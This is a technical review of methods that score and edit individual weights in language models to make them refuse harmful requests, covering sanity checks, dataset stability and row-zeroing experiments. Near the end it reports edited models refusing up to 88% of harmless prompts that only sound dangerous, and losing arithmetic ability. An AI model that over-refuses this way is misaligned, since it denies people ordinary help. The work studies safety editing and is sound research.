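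A set difference uses only the order of the scores, so the two rankings don't need a common unit. It assumes that the utility data exercise everything the editor wants to keep. If the utility data include no chemistry prompts, a weight that the model needs for chemistry homework won't be on the utility list, but it may well be on the harm list, because some harmful replies also use chemistry.

### Comparing two replies to one prompt

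Yi and colleagues tested a different remedy as an alternative to the selection method that NLSR normally uses. Each calibration example has a prompt, a safe reply and an unsafe reply. The loss comes from direct preference optimisation, a way of training a model to prefer one reply to another:

L = −log σ(β·m)

m = log[π(safe)/π_ref(safe)] − log[π(unsafe)/π_ref(unsafe)]

Here π is the probability that the model gives to a reply, π_ref is the probability under a fixed reference model, β is a positive constant and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The importance score is again |W · ∂L/∂W|. Differentiating shows what it measures:

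∂L/∂W = −β · (1 − σ(βm)) · [∂log π(safe)/∂W − ∂log π(unsafe)/∂W]

A weight that supports both replies equally makes the bracket zero, so weights used for grammar get a score of zero if both replies depend on them equally. But a log-probability is a sum over tokens, and a long harmful answer uses more grammar than a short refusal, so these weights may still get a nonzero score. The factor in front of the bracket also approaches zero when the model prefers the safe reply much more strongly than the reference model does. An ordinary refusal loss flattens in the same way. If the reference is the model itself, m is zero and the factor is β/2 for every pair.

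In NLSR's repair, which copies weights from a safer model, the preference score brought no gain:

| Selection of weights | Unsafe replies |
|---|---|
| No repair | 56.6% |
| Random | 46.1% |
| Magnitude times activation | 31.4% |
| Preference pairs | 31.3% |
| Weight times gradient | 30.1% |
| NLSR's own method | 20.4% |

Preference pairs also took 680 seconds, compared with 387 for weight times gradient. The comparison is a lenient test of specificity, because copying a weight used for grammar from a healthy model does little damage. Accuracy on the customer's task was about 96% for every selection, including the random one. Deleting poorly chosen weights would do much more damage.

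### Comparing activations

*Multilingual Safety Alignment Via Sparse Weight Editing* selects MLP units without using any replies. It runs harmful and harmless queries through the model and takes the difference between each unit's average activations on the two sets. A unit qualifies in either of two ways:

- its difference is unusually large compared with those of other units in the layer (a z-score);
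- its difference is large compared with the unit's own variation within the two sets (Cohen's d).

Cohen's d is meant to exclude units that respond very strongly to a single harmful query, since such a response raises the variation as well as the average. But a unit needs to pass only one test, so these units can still qualify through their z-scores.

The method assumes that a unit which is more active on harmful queries influences how the model answers them. A score based on activations alone can't show whether this is true, or whether the unit promotes refusal or compliance. Wei and colleagues found that simple classifiers could distinguish harmful from harmless instructions with over 95% accuracy using the activations of any one of more than half of the attention heads. Information about harmfulness is evidently widespread, and a head that carries it isn't necessarily responsible for the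 refusal.

The two sets of queries also come from different sources. The harmful ones are from collections of harmful questions, and the harmless ones are from the NaturalReasoning dataset. The model's response to any consistent difference in subject, length or style will therefore look like a response to harm.

The paper's edit includes a second safeguard, a penalty for changing what the selected weights do on harmless inputs. This may be why the selection matters fairly little. On Llama-3.2-1B, the edit reduced the success rate of attacks from 28.3% to 17.5%. With units chosen by a linear classifier instead, the rate fell to 14.9%.

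### A contrastive margin

Eswar and colleagues compare replies and prompts at the same time. They look at the last position of the prompt, before the model has written anything, and compute

m(x) = average logit of refusal openings − average logit of compliance openings

The openings are the first tokens of phrases like "Unfortunately" on one side and "Sure" on the other. Their algorithm uses averages, although their text defines the margin with the highest logit in each set. The average is the more convenient choice for attribution because it is linear in the logits. They score whole rows of weights, using harmful prompts and matched benign ones:

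1. Compute each row's signed contribution to the margin on every prompt.
2. Keep only contributions towards compliance, and average them separately over the harmful and the benign prompts.
3. Turn each average into a percentile rank within its layer, from 0 to 1.
4. Subtract the benign rank from the harmful rank.
5. Subtract λ times the row's percentile rank for predicting ordinary text, where λ sets how strongly to protect language modelling.

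The margin cancels whatever helps refusal and compliance equally, and the subtraction in step 4 cancels whatever encourages compliance on every prompt. A high-scoring row promotes compliance mainly when the prompt is harmful, and zeroing such rows increased refusals. The cancellation is only approximate because steps 2 and 3 aren't linear. A row that adds 3 towards compliance on one harmful prompt and 3 towards refusal on another averages 1.5 instead of 0.

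### Three weights compared

A small example with three weights shows how the remedies differ. A grammar weight helps with all text, a compliance weight makes the model more willing to follow any instruction, and a harm-only weight affects only harmful replies. Suppose every effect is linear, so that signed weight times gradient is exact, and that 3 is the lowest score on both lists used for the set difference. For simplicity, the last row uses raw contributions instead of percentile ranks, with λ = 0.5.

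| Score | Grammar weight | Compliance weight | Harm-only weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful reply alone | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Ordinary answer alone | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Set difference | excluded | excluded | selected |
| Harmful reply minus ordinary answer | 6 − 5 = 1 | 5 − 5 = 0 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Preference pair (harmful reply minus refusal) | 6 − 6 = 0 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 4 − 0 = 4 |
| Activation difference | 3 − 3 = 0 | 2 − 2 = 0 | 2 − 0 = 2 |
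| Contrastive margin with penalty | (0 − 0) − 2.5 = −2.5 | (3 − 3) − 0 = 0 | (3 − 0) − 0 = 3 |

The score on harmful replies alone ranks the harm-only weight last. Every remedy except preference pairs ranks it first. Preference pairs rank the compliance weight higher because they include no harmless prompts. Deleting the compliance weight would make the model refuse ordinary requests.

The set difference is sensitive to its threshold. It would still keep the grammar weight if that weight's utility score were 3.1, but would select it for deletion if the score were 2.9. Subtraction gives the weight 2.9 in the first case and 3.1 in the second, so it ranks below the harm-only weight in both. The set difference would also keep a shared weight with a harm score of 60 and a utility score of 3.1, although deleting that weight would reduce harm more than deleting all three weights in the table and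 reduce utility less than deleting the grammar weight. Subtraction ranks the shared weight first, with a score of 56.9.

Subtraction works only if the two scores are on a common scale. Suppose the editor measures harm per reply but utility per token, and ordinary answers have 100 tokens. The grammar weight's utility score falls from 5 to 0.05, and its difference of 5.95 now exceeds the harm-only weight's 4. The set difference is unaffected if the editor takes a fixed share of each ranking, because rescaling doesn't change the order. Percentile ranks provide a common scale, but they discard sizes, so scores of 6 and 60 can have neighbouring ranks. Correlations already share a scale, so Miao and colleagues compare them directly when they connect their selected units into pathways. They keep a link between two units only if the correlation between the units' activity is higher on unsafe examples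 than on harmless ones by at least a fixed amount.

The scores must also be linear if their difference is to predict anything. For a linear score S,

S(H) − λ·S(U) = S(H − λU)

so subtracting the scores is the same as scoring one combined measure, in which λ states how much utility counts against harm. Unsigned scores break this equality. Consider a weight that adds 3 to the harmful reply and takes 3 away from ordinary answers, which makes it ideal for deletion. With signs its difference is 3 − (−3) = 6, but without them it is 3 − 3 = 0. A set difference of unsigned scores would exclude the weight too, since it is on both lists.

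### The choice of harm measure

None of these remedies can make up for a harm measure that captures the wrong thing. The likelihood of a harmful reply covers the whole answer, including the dangerous knowledge in it, but only in one particular wording. An edit can lower this likelihood by making the model give the same instructions in different words or write nonsense. Most tokens in a long reply are also ordinary English, which is a large part of why the weights that handle grammar score so highly.

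The likelihood of a refusal is also tied to one wording. Wei and colleagues found that the set difference worked about as well with only the opening judgement of each refusal as with full refusals, although this shortened the average example from 176 tokens to 49. The opening therefore seems to contain most of what their method takes from a refusal, and it is hard to tell from this whether the score reflects the decision to refuse or just the words "I am sorry".

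The first-token margin avoids the long stretches of routine text, but depends even more on how replies begin. A model can open with "Unfortunately" and then give the instructions anyway. Some openings are ambiguous, since "I must decline" and "I can help with that" normally share the first token "I". A weight that supplies dangerous knowledge may not affect the margin, so the measure is better suited to finding weights that make a model agree to help than weights that make it able to help.

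Eswar and colleagues acknowledge that the classifier judging their edited models also responds to the wording of refusals, so a model that had learned only refusal-like openings could satisfy both the score and the test. They think this unlikely because the refusals carried over to a benchmark with 45 harm categories that the edit had not used. But the model could start its replies the same way on any subject, so this result doesn't rule out the problem. They recommend using a judge that handles many different refusal templates, which would be a more convincing check.

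The choice between response and prompt tokens raises the same problem. Once a reply begins with an apology, much of the rest follows from it, so scores computed on response tokens also credit weights that merely continue a refusal. Prompt tokens come before the decision to refuse or comply, but scores computed on them credit weights that recognise the subject or phrasing of the request, which in a jailbreak may include the role-play. The last position of the prompt is a reasonable compromise because the model has processed the whole request but has not started the reply. Whichever tokens the editor uses, averaging a signed score over several wordings of the same request and reply would make it depend less on any one wording.

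### Is harmful behaviour separable at all?

All of this assumes that some weights matter much more for harm than for anything else. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) give reasons to doubt this in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the directions in weight space along which safety training had moved the model most. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained models on either maths problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each change that lay along those directions. The part kept from maths training improved maths more than an equally large change along random directions did, and the part kept from harmful training likewise increased harmfulness more. The directions therefore mattered for learning in general and were not specific to safety.

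A second experiment mixed harmful and maths examples in a ratio of one to four. Removing the part of the change that lay along the supposed safety directions reduced harmfulness about as fast as removing random parts, but reduced maths accuracy faster. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that safety is entangled with general learning, and that defences that filter out such directions will reduce utility as well as harmfulness.

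Their result is strong evidence against one way of isolating safety, but it doesn't settle whether individual weights can be specific to safety. Each of their directions combines many weights, and a direction can serve several purposes even if a few of its weights serve only one. The overlap also seems to vary within a model. Wei and colleagues found that the top weights for safety and for utility coincided less in MLP layers than in attention layers. Zhang and colleagues looked only at attention, which may partly explain why their two lists were so similar.

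## Do the scores pass sanity checks?

A sanity check changes something that should affect a score, such as the model or the labels, and compares the scores before and after. It doesn't require knowing which weights are responsible, so an editor can run it before making any edits.

### Randomising the model and the labels

Adebayo and colleagues designed two sanity checks for pixel attributions. In the model-randomisation test, they replaced a network's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working down, and compared the attributions with the originals after each step. In the label-randomisation test, they trained a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, then compared the two networks' attributions. An attribution that hardly changes in the first test can't explain what the network learned, and one that hardly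 changes in the second can't explain how the images relate to their labels.

Plain gradients changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, gave almost the same picture however many layers were random. With gradient times input and integrated gradients, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks had random weights, and the absolute values still ranked the pixels in a similar order. When the signs were kept, however, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the input, and Adebayo and colleagues found that the input's structure dominates the product even when the gradient is pure noise.

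Two later papers dispute what these tests show. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that a handwritten digit is usually the only object in its image, so a map that highlights the digit may be correct for the trained network even if an untrained network produces the same map. They therefore built tasks where the correct map depends on the training. In one, they combined digits with shapes and trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object for each network and passed the test. They still think nobody should use a method that ignores the model, but they suspect the test is too weak to separate the existing methods.

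Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the randomisation test favours noisy attributions. They prove that an attribution made of uncorrelated random values does extremely well on the usual similarity measure, because it looks different every time. They also prove that random upper layers preserve some of the original pattern. Suppose two groups contain the same number of activations, but the activations in one are at least ten times as large. When both groups feed a unit through random weights, the chance that the smaller activations outweigh a positive contribution from the larger ones is about 3%. A faithful attribution should therefore keep some of its structure after those layers are randomised. In their experiments, guided backpropagation did worse than gradients on the randomisation test but better at finding image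 patches whose blurring lowered the network's prediction. They recommend using the test only as a pass-or-fail check, not to rank the methods that pass.

### The same tests on weights

Magnitude times activation fails the model-randomisation test by construction. Suppose an editor scores the weights of one layer on a fixed text. The inputs to that layer depend only on the text and on earlier layers, so replacing the weights of every later layer with random numbers doesn't change |W_ij|, ‖X_j‖₂ or their product, the score. In a model with 32 blocks, for example, the scores in the first block don't depend on the other 31. But after the replacement, the harm measure H no longer has anything to do with harm, and the ablation effects can take any size or sign.

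This argument holds only if the text stays fixed. Wei and colleagues let the model write its own calibration refusals. A randomised model would write gibberish, so the scores would change, but only because the text was different.

In the layer with three outputs, if the later layers changed so that H was h3 − h1 instead of h1 − h3, every ablation effect would reverse sign, but every magnitude-times-activation score would stay the same.

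Weight times gradient does depend on the later layers, but its unsigned form depends on them less than one might expect. Let g be the gradient for a weight in the trained model and g′ its gradient after randomisation. The two scores have a factor in common:

log|W·g| = log|W| + log|g|

log|W·g′| = log|W| + log|g′|

If g, g′ and W are independent, and both gradients have the same spread, the correlation between the log scores is

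Var(log|W|) / (Var(log|W|) + Var(log|g|))

This equals ½ if the weights and gradients are all normally distributed around zero. The signed scores W·g and W·g′ are uncorrelated under the same assumptions. This matches what Adebayo and colleagues saw for pixels, with the weight in place of the input.

A full label-randomisation test would take a lot of compute, because it requires safety-training a second copy of the model with refusals and compliant answers assigned to prompts at random. A version that needs less compute keeps the model and swaps the calibration responses, so that each harmful prompt is paired with a compliant answer instead of a refusal. If the score uses only prompt tokens, as in the method of Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues, the swap has no effect on the activations, because a language model processes text from left to right and nothing computed on the prompt depends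 on the response. If the score uses response tokens, it will change, but that could be just because the words are different.

| Change | Magnitude times activation | Weight times gradient, unsigned | Weight times gradient, signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomise all later layers | identical | still correlated | uncorrelated |
| Replace H with −H | identical | identical | opposite sign |
| Swap the responses, score only prompt tokens | identical | different | different |

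*Antidote* compares harmful and harmless calibration data, which is close to a label test. The two gave nearly equal results, suggesting that the labels had little influence on the ranking.

### What does a failure prove?

Adebayo and colleagues reason from invariances, which are changes to the model or data that leave a method's output the same. Every method has some, and a user can reject a method if one of its invariances is incompatible with the task. A safety editor wants to change H, but magnitude times activation stays the same when the computation that turns the layer's output into H changes, so it can't be a measure of causal contribution.

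It may still be correlated with one. Suppose the later layers are random, so that the sensitivities δ_it are independent, with mean zero and variance σ². Over all such random layers, the first-order effect of zeroing a weight, −W_ij · Σ_t δ_it · X_jt, has an average of zero and an average square of

σ² · W_ij² · ‖X_j‖² = σ² · S_ij²

The score is therefore proportional to the typical size of a weight's effect when nothing is known about the later layers. It is a reasonable estimate of the effect's size but doesn't indicate its direction. This helps explain why high-scoring weights can matter more than random ones even though the score fails the test. However, an editor has access to the later layers and could use them.

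The failure also doesn't prove that the ranking is wrong for a particular trained model. Training may have sent the strongest signals to the outputs that matter most for harm. The score would then give a good ranking, just as a map of the digit is correct for a trained digit classifier. But it would give the same ranking if training had done the opposite, so only an edit can distinguish the two cases.

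Passing the model-randomisation test proves even less, because drawing a new random score for every weight would pass it perfectly. Binder and colleagues note that gradients in deep networks resemble noise, so some of the sensitivity of weight times gradient to randomisation may be noise too. An editor can check this by recomputing the scores on the unmodified model with a fresh sample of similar prompts. If the new sample changes the scores as much as randomising the later layers does, the pass means little.

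The test's result also depends on how much of the model is randomised. Binder and colleagues found that randomising one layer in a network with skip connections left its logits strongly correlated with the originals, because most of the signal bypassed the random layer. The residual stream in language models lets signal bypass a block in a similar way. If only one block is randomised, a stable score may therefore be correct, so an editor should randomise everything above the layer or first confirm that the ablation effects have changed.

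### Shuffling, reinitialising and inverting

Pruning researchers have developed checks of their own, which act on the selected weights instead of the scores. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Pruning Neural Networks at Initialization*, applied three of them to methods that delete weights before training:

- **Shuffling:** delete the same number of weights from each layer, but choose them at random within the layer.
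- **Reinitialising:** keep the same choice of weights, but draw new starting values for the survivors.
- **Inverting:** delete the highest-scoring weights instead of the lowest-scoring ones.

They then trained the pruned image classifiers and compared accuracy. The methods were plain magnitude, SNIP (weight times gradient), the synaptic-flow score of Tanaka and colleagues, and GraSP, which is designed to preserve the flow of gradients. All four kept or improved their accuracy after shuffling, and new starting values made no difference. Inverting the scores lowered accuracy for every method except GraSP, which did just as well when the weights with the worst scores were kept. Frankle and colleagues conclude that the useful information in these scores was how much to delete from each layer, not which weights to delete. In *Why is Pruning at Initialization Immune to Reinitializing and Shuffling?*,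 Singh and Liu (2021) offer the partial explanation that neither shuffling nor reinitializing changes the distribution of a layer's surviving weights very much.

Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, also corrupted the data. They computed the scores on images with scrambled pixels and random labels, then trained the pruned networks on the real data. These networks were as accurate as those pruned with scores from the real images. They then dropped the scores and chose which weights to keep within each layer at random, using a simple formula that keeps fewer weights in deeper layers. With 95% of the weights removed, one such classifier reached 91.6% accuracy, compared with 91.2% for SNIP and 91.8% for GraSP.

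These failures don't transfer directly to safety editing, because the networks were untrained and their gradients couldn't reflect anything learned. When Frankle and colleagues pruned by magnitude after training, shuffling did lower accuracy, and SNIP became more sensitive to the checks the later in training they applied it. Su and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a method that prunes a trained network by magnitude and then retrains it. At 95% deletion, its accuracy fell from 93.0% to 91.3% when they shuffled the surviving values within each layer, and to 92.0% when they used only half the data to choose the weights.

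A more recent method passes the checks much earlier in training. In *Winning the Lottery by Preserving Network Training Dynamics with Concrete Ticket Search*, Arora and Teuscher (2025) give every weight a probability of survival and adjust all the probabilities together by gradient descent, instead of scoring weights one at a time. The weights themselves stay frozen, and the adjustment aims to keep the pruned network's outputs close to those of the full one. Shuffling and inverting both lowered accuracy, as they should. So did reinitialising, which they tested on a variant that prunes before any training.

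With only 1.44% of the weights left, the main method reached 80.3% accuracy on a standard image task, against 67.7% for SNIP and 70.2% for the synaptic-flow score. A compute-heavy method that repeatedly trains and prunes reached 80.9%. Arora and Teuscher blame the older scores' poor results on first-order estimates that treat each deletion as independent. In support, they show that SNIP often does worse than plain magnitude pruning even at preserving the loss, which is what SNIP is designed to do. The accuracy comparison is not quite fair, since their main method prunes after a little training and SNIP prunes before any. Their variant that prunes at the start is better evidence that timing isn't the whole explanation.

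For a safety editor, shuffling amounts to a layer-matched random control, a random set of weights with the same number in each layer as the edit. If deleting the control weights reduces harm just as much, the score contributed only the number of weights to delete in each layer. Many safety edits select the same share of weights from every row or matrix, so this rule, rather than the score, determines even those numbers.

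The random control is too easy to beat when the score includes magnitude, because high-scoring weights are then larger than random ones and deleting them disturbs the model more, regardless of their function. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used a fairer control that also matched the magnitudes. An editor could also shuffle the scores within each column, which keeps the number of edited weights per input but changes which outputs they feed. If the edit still works as well, the score has only found active inputs.

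Inverting the ranking is more informative for signed scores than for unsigned ones. If the scores are right, deleting the weights with the most negative signed scores should make the model more harmful, while deleting the weights with the lowest unsigned scores should have little effect. The first prediction is much more likely to fail if the scores are wrong. Reinitialising weights is of little use here because it makes sense only if training follows, and most safety edits have no training step.

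### Do ten datasets give the same weights?

A score should also stay the same when something irrelevant changes. *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?* (Li, Su and colleagues, 2026) calls one version of this requirement convergent identifiability. It means that a method should find the same safety-critical part of the model whichever safety dataset it uses, even if the datasets cover different kinds of harm.

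They tested four published methods on models from several families, including Llama, Mistral and Qwen:

- Wei and colleagues' method selects individual weights, by either magnitude times activation or weight times gradient.
- SafeNeuron selects rows and columns whose removal changes the model's internal representation most, and keeps those that rank high for every harmful prompt in the dataset.
- *NLSR* selects weights in low-rank adapters.
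- SafeLayer selects a run of consecutive middle layers.

For each of the first three, Li and colleagues used the original paper's dataset and nine samples of the same size from a large public collection. For the two weight scores, each dataset had 128 harmful requests with refusals, and they selected the top 1% to 9% of every weight matrix. They measured agreement by intersection over union, the number of components selected with all ten datasets divided by the number selected with at least one, which is 1 when the ten selections are identical. They then repeated the comparison after using the set difference of Wei and colleagues to remove everything that also ranked high on ordinary instructions.

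| Method | Overlap of ten selections | After removing utility components |
|---|---|---|
| Magnitude times activation | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| SafeNeuron | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| *NLSR* | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

Li and colleagues could reproduce only the first stage of SafeLayer. With every dataset, the models began to process harmful and harmless prompts differently in the middle layers. The second stage locates the exact layers by scaling them and counting how often the model refuses harmless questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Li and colleagues could not match the published refusal counts, and three sets of questions gave different layers. They conclude that current methods do not find a stable region independent of the dataset, but add that this doesn't refute the methods' demonstrated effects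 in particular settings.

### How much overlap should we expect?

Whether 0.57 is a lot depends on the comparison. If ten selections each took a random share q of the weights, the expected overlap would be about

q¹⁰ / (1 − (1 − q)¹⁰)

This is roughly 10⁻¹⁹ for q = 1% and below 10⁻¹⁰ for q = 9%. Every overlap in the table is far above chance.

Intersection over union across ten sets is also a strict measure, since a weight counts toward the intersection only if it is in all ten. If the overlap is r, the share of each selection common to all ten lies between r and 10r/(1 + 9r). At the 1% threshold on Llama-2-7B, magnitude times activation had an overlap of 0.57, so between 57% and 93% of each selection was common to all ten. Weight times gradient had an overlap of 0.29, which gives a range of 29% to 80%. Weights just above and just below the cutoff have almost equal scores, so swapping them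 lowers the overlap but changes an edit little.

But random selection is a poor null hypothesis. All ten rankings come from the same model, and sharing |W| is enough to make them agree. The formula for the correlation between log scores applies here too, with ‖X_j‖ in place of the gradient. For normally distributed weights, log|W| has a variance of about 1.23. Suppose log‖X_j‖ has a variance of 0.25, so that inputs typically differ from the average by a factor of about 1.6. Then two datasets with unrelated activation norms would still give log scores with a correlation of 0.83.

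Plain magnitude ignores the data, so its overlap is exactly 1 on any collection of datasets. It satisfies convergent identifiability perfectly but contains no information about harm. A ranking can be very stable and still be causally wrong, so the higher overlap of magnitude times activation is no reason to prefer it to weight times gradient.

A better null is the overlap between the same model's rankings on harmful and benign data. Both rankings depend on |W| and on any inputs that are active on all text. Only agreement among rankings from different harmful datasets that exceeds this overlap can be evidence about harm.

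The results of Li and colleagues allow an estimate. On Llama-2-7B, with a threshold of 1% for both harmful and ordinary data, removing the utility weights lowered the overlap for magnitude times activation from 0.57 to 0.31. Let r be the overlap before the removal, r′ the overlap after it, and f the share of the common core (the weights selected with all ten datasets) that also ranks in the top 1% on ordinary instructions. The removal takes the fraction f out of the core and at least as many weights out of the union, which gives

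f ≥ (r − r′) / (r · (1 − r′))

For magnitude times activation, f is at least 0.66, so about two-thirds or more of the weights top-ranked for all ten harmful datasets are also top-ranked for ordinary text. For weight times gradient, where the overlap fell from 0.29 to 0.20, f is at least 0.39. Much of the overlap between harmful datasets is therefore unrelated to safety, especially for magnitude times activation. The overlap that remains after the removal is still far above what random selection would give.

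### Is one set of weights for every harm a fair demand?

Convergent identifiability assumes that there is a single set of relevant weights. If a model uses different weights for answers about drugs and cybercrime, an accurate score should rank the weights differently for each subject, and perfect overlap would be a sign of error. Expecting overlap is more reasonable for refusals, which Li and colleagues used as responses for the weight scores, because a model could refuse every kind of request by the same mechanism. Even then, the model may need different weights to recognise harmful requests about different subjects.

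Their results suggest that the content of the data does matter. In one test with SafeNeuron on Llama-3-8B, they added datasets one at a time and tracked the overlap that remained after removing utility components. The nine samples from the public collection were nearly identical in meaning, and adding one of them last lowered the overlap by only 3.3%. The original dataset differed slightly in meaning from the others, and adding it last lowered the overlap by 23.7%.

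Li and colleagues also built datasets that each covered a single kind of harm. The datasets for the two weight scores covered cybercrime, drugs, threats to national security, human trafficking and violence. The more similar two categories were in meaning, the more their selected weights overlapped after utility weights were removed, with correlations between 0.51 and 0.77. For SafeNeuron, with twelve categories, the correlations were only 0.12 to 0.28. Five categories give just ten pairs, so the higher correlations are uncertain, and some are not statistically significant. These higher correlations may arise because the model uses different weights to refuse different harms, or because the scores simply reflect the subject of the prompt, since a text about drugs activates different inputs from a text about hacking.

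Measuring ablation effects could distinguish these explanations. A faithful score should be as stable across datasets as the effects, but no more stable. Because an editor can't measure the effect of every weight, they could zero a few hundred groups of weights and record how much each deletion changes H on each category of harm. If the effects agree across categories but the scores don't, the scores are noisy or depend on the subject matter. If the effects also differ, there is no single set of important weights to find, and the editor should keep a separate score for each category.

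It is fair, though, to expect rankings from two samples of the same kind of harm to agree, because the intended behaviour is the same and only the prompts differ. If the rankings disagree by more than the ablation effects do, 128 examples may be too few.

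## Do high-scoring weights change behaviour when edited?

To test whether the top-scoring weights matter, an editor can change them in one copy of a model and an equal number of other weights in a second copy, then compare how the two copies behave.

### Zeroing rows from both ends of the ranking

Eswar and colleagues tested seven ways of ranking the rows of a model's weight matrices. Zeroing a row and its constant in b sets one output of one layer to zero. They ranked the rows of all layers together, zeroed a share of the lowest-ranked rows, and measured perplexity on Wikipedia text. They then repeated the test with the highest-ranked rows. If a ranking is good, zeroing the lowest-ranked rows should raise perplexity only a little, while zeroing the highest-ranked rows should raise it a lot. The calibration data were 128 short Wikipedia passages, so this test concerns language in general,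 not safety.

Four of the rankings don't use information from later layers: random scores, average magnitude, magnitude times activation, and mean activation, which is the average size of the row's output. The other three trace credit back from the model's loss: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, and a consensus that averages the ranks from the first two. The table gives results for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which before editing had a perplexity of 10.6 and averaged 67.1% on eight standard tests.

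| Ranking | Perplexity, lowest 30% zeroed | Perplexity, highest 30% zeroed | Accuracy, lowest 10% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 762,286 | 645,432 | 31.3% |
| Magnitude | 1,050,000 | 2,030,000 | 30.1% |
| Magnitude times activation | 360,083 | 976,078 | 27.8% |
| Mean activation | 139,874 | 930,749 | 27.7% |
| Relevance propagation | 830 | 8,320,000 | 32.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 97.8 | 1,400,000 | 58.4% |
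| Consensus | 66.1 | 1,540,000 | 58.0% |

The apparent advantage of magnitude times activation over random selection is meaningless here, because both edited models had collapsed. For comparison, a model that guessed uniformly among the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary would have a perplexity of about 128,000. The result does show that the lowest-scoring 30% included rows the model needed to function.

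Smaller edits are more informative. Zeroing the lowest-scoring 5% of rows gave a perplexity of 77,800 when rows were scored by magnitude times activation, and 13.3 when they were scored by integrated gradients. Zeroing two batches of random rows gave 5,647 and 101. The rows rated least important by magnitude times activation therefore did more damage when zeroed than random rows did, and more than the top 5% by the same score, which gave 38,100.

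The score did much better on one model, Gemma-3-12B. Zeroing the 10% of rows it ranked lowest left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing the 10% that integrated gradients ranked lowest raised it to 57.1. The rows the score picked may do nothing on text, since Gemma 3 also processes images. Zeroing its lowest 15% raised perplexity to 15,100.

### Was the comparison fair?

Sun and colleagues designed magnitude times activation for single weights. To score a whole row, Eswar and colleagues add up the scores of its weights:

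S_i = Σ_j |W_ij| · RMS(X_j)

where RMS(X_j) is the root mean square of input j over the calibration data. Zeroing the row removes the output Σ_j W_ij·X_j, and S_i is only an upper limit on that output's typical size, since contributions within a row can cancel. Mean activation measures the output itself, so it is the better local score for this edit.

The original rule also never compares one row with another. Omitting δ_i, the sensitivity of later layers to a row's output, causes the most error in such comparisons, and pooling the layers makes this worse. Magnitude times activation gave higher scores to later layers, so its lowest-scoring rows came disproportionately from earlier layers, which the attribution methods rated as more important.

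A control by Eswar and colleagues shows how much the choice of layers matters. They zeroed as many rows in each layer as each attribution method had, but picked the rows at random. With the layer counts from relevance propagation, random rows gave a perplexity of 459, better than the 830 for the method's rows. With the counts from integrated gradients, random rows gave 1,301, worse than the 97.8 for the method's rows.

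Most of the improvement over fully random selection therefore comes from choosing the right number of rows per layer. Frankle and colleagues found a similar result for pruning before training. Integrated gradients also identified dispensable rows within layers, but relevance propagation did no better than chance at this on either LLaMA-3.1-8B or Qwen3-8B.

The test is strong evidence against using summed magnitude-times-activation scores to choose rows across a whole model. It provides little evidence about the original rule, which fixes each layer's share in advance.

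### Stable rankings that fail

Eswar and colleagues also checked how much each ranking depended on the amount of calibration data. They recomputed the scores on 8 of the 128 passages and compared each new ranking with the original by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when the order is identical. The correlation was 0.9998 for magnitude times activation, 0.965 for integrated gradients and 0.913 for relevance propagation. Magnitude times activation was the most stable of the three, but zeroing its lowest-scoring rows did the most damage.

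Shared weight magnitudes again account for much of this agreement, and summing over thousands of inputs averages out much of the remaining variation.

Switching the calibration text from Wikipedia to general web pages gave a similar result. The lowest 30% by magnitude times activation hardly changed, with an overlap (intersection over union) of 0.99. The rows selected by relevance propagation had an overlap of only 0.65, but zeroing the new selection gave a perplexity of 732, close to the earlier 830.

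Integrated gradients were both more stable than relevance propagation and better at finding dispensable rows, so instability isn't a sign of a better score. Agreement between samples shows only that there are enough data to produce a consistent ranking.

### Zeroing rows to make a model refuse

For their safety test, Eswar and colleagues ranked rows by the contrastive margin described earlier, which is larger for rows that promote compliance mainly on harmful prompts. They computed it on 64 matched pairs of harmful and harmless prompts for each of five subjects. They then zeroed the top-ranked rows, varying the share of rows zeroed and the level of protection for ordinary language.

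Among the settings that kept refusals of matched harmless prompts to 10% or less and perplexity to 100 or less, they picked the one with the most refusals of harmful prompts. For comparison, they zeroed layer-matched random rows. These are the results for relevance propagation on LLaMA-3.1-8B, with the controls averaged over three draws:

| Subject | Rows zeroed | Harmful prompts refused, chosen rows | Harmful prompts refused, random rows |
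|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The unedited model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts. Zeroing the chosen rows raised that figure, while zeroing random rows lowered it, so general damage doesn't explain the increase. This is direct evidence that, within layers, the method found particular rows whose removal makes refusal more likely.

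The rates for the chosen rows are probably somewhat optimistic, because Eswar and colleagues appear to have picked the settings using the same prompts on which they report results. But random selection with its own best setting still reached only 38.4% on hate.

The edits had large side effects. After the hate edit, the model refused 78% of harmless prompts written to look dangerous, up from about 30%. After the crime edit, it refused 88%. Accuracy on school arithmetic problems fell from 51.0% to 29.2% after the hate edit and to 18.8% after the crime edit. Yet the hate-edited model refused only 0.4% of the matched harmless prompts. Those prompts evidently lack whatever triggers its refusals, so they are a poor test of over-refusal.

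The medical and legal edits damaged the model far more. Both reduced arithmetic accuracy to zero and cut the score on a general knowledge test from 68% to about 23%, so the large advantage of these edits over edits to random rows matters little in practice. Eswar and colleagues present the edited models as research tools and label them unfit for deployment.

Zeroing whole rows is a coarse edit, which explains part of the accuracy loss. Zeroing just 1% of rows at random cut arithmetic accuracy by 43 percentage points, about twice the loss from the hate edit.

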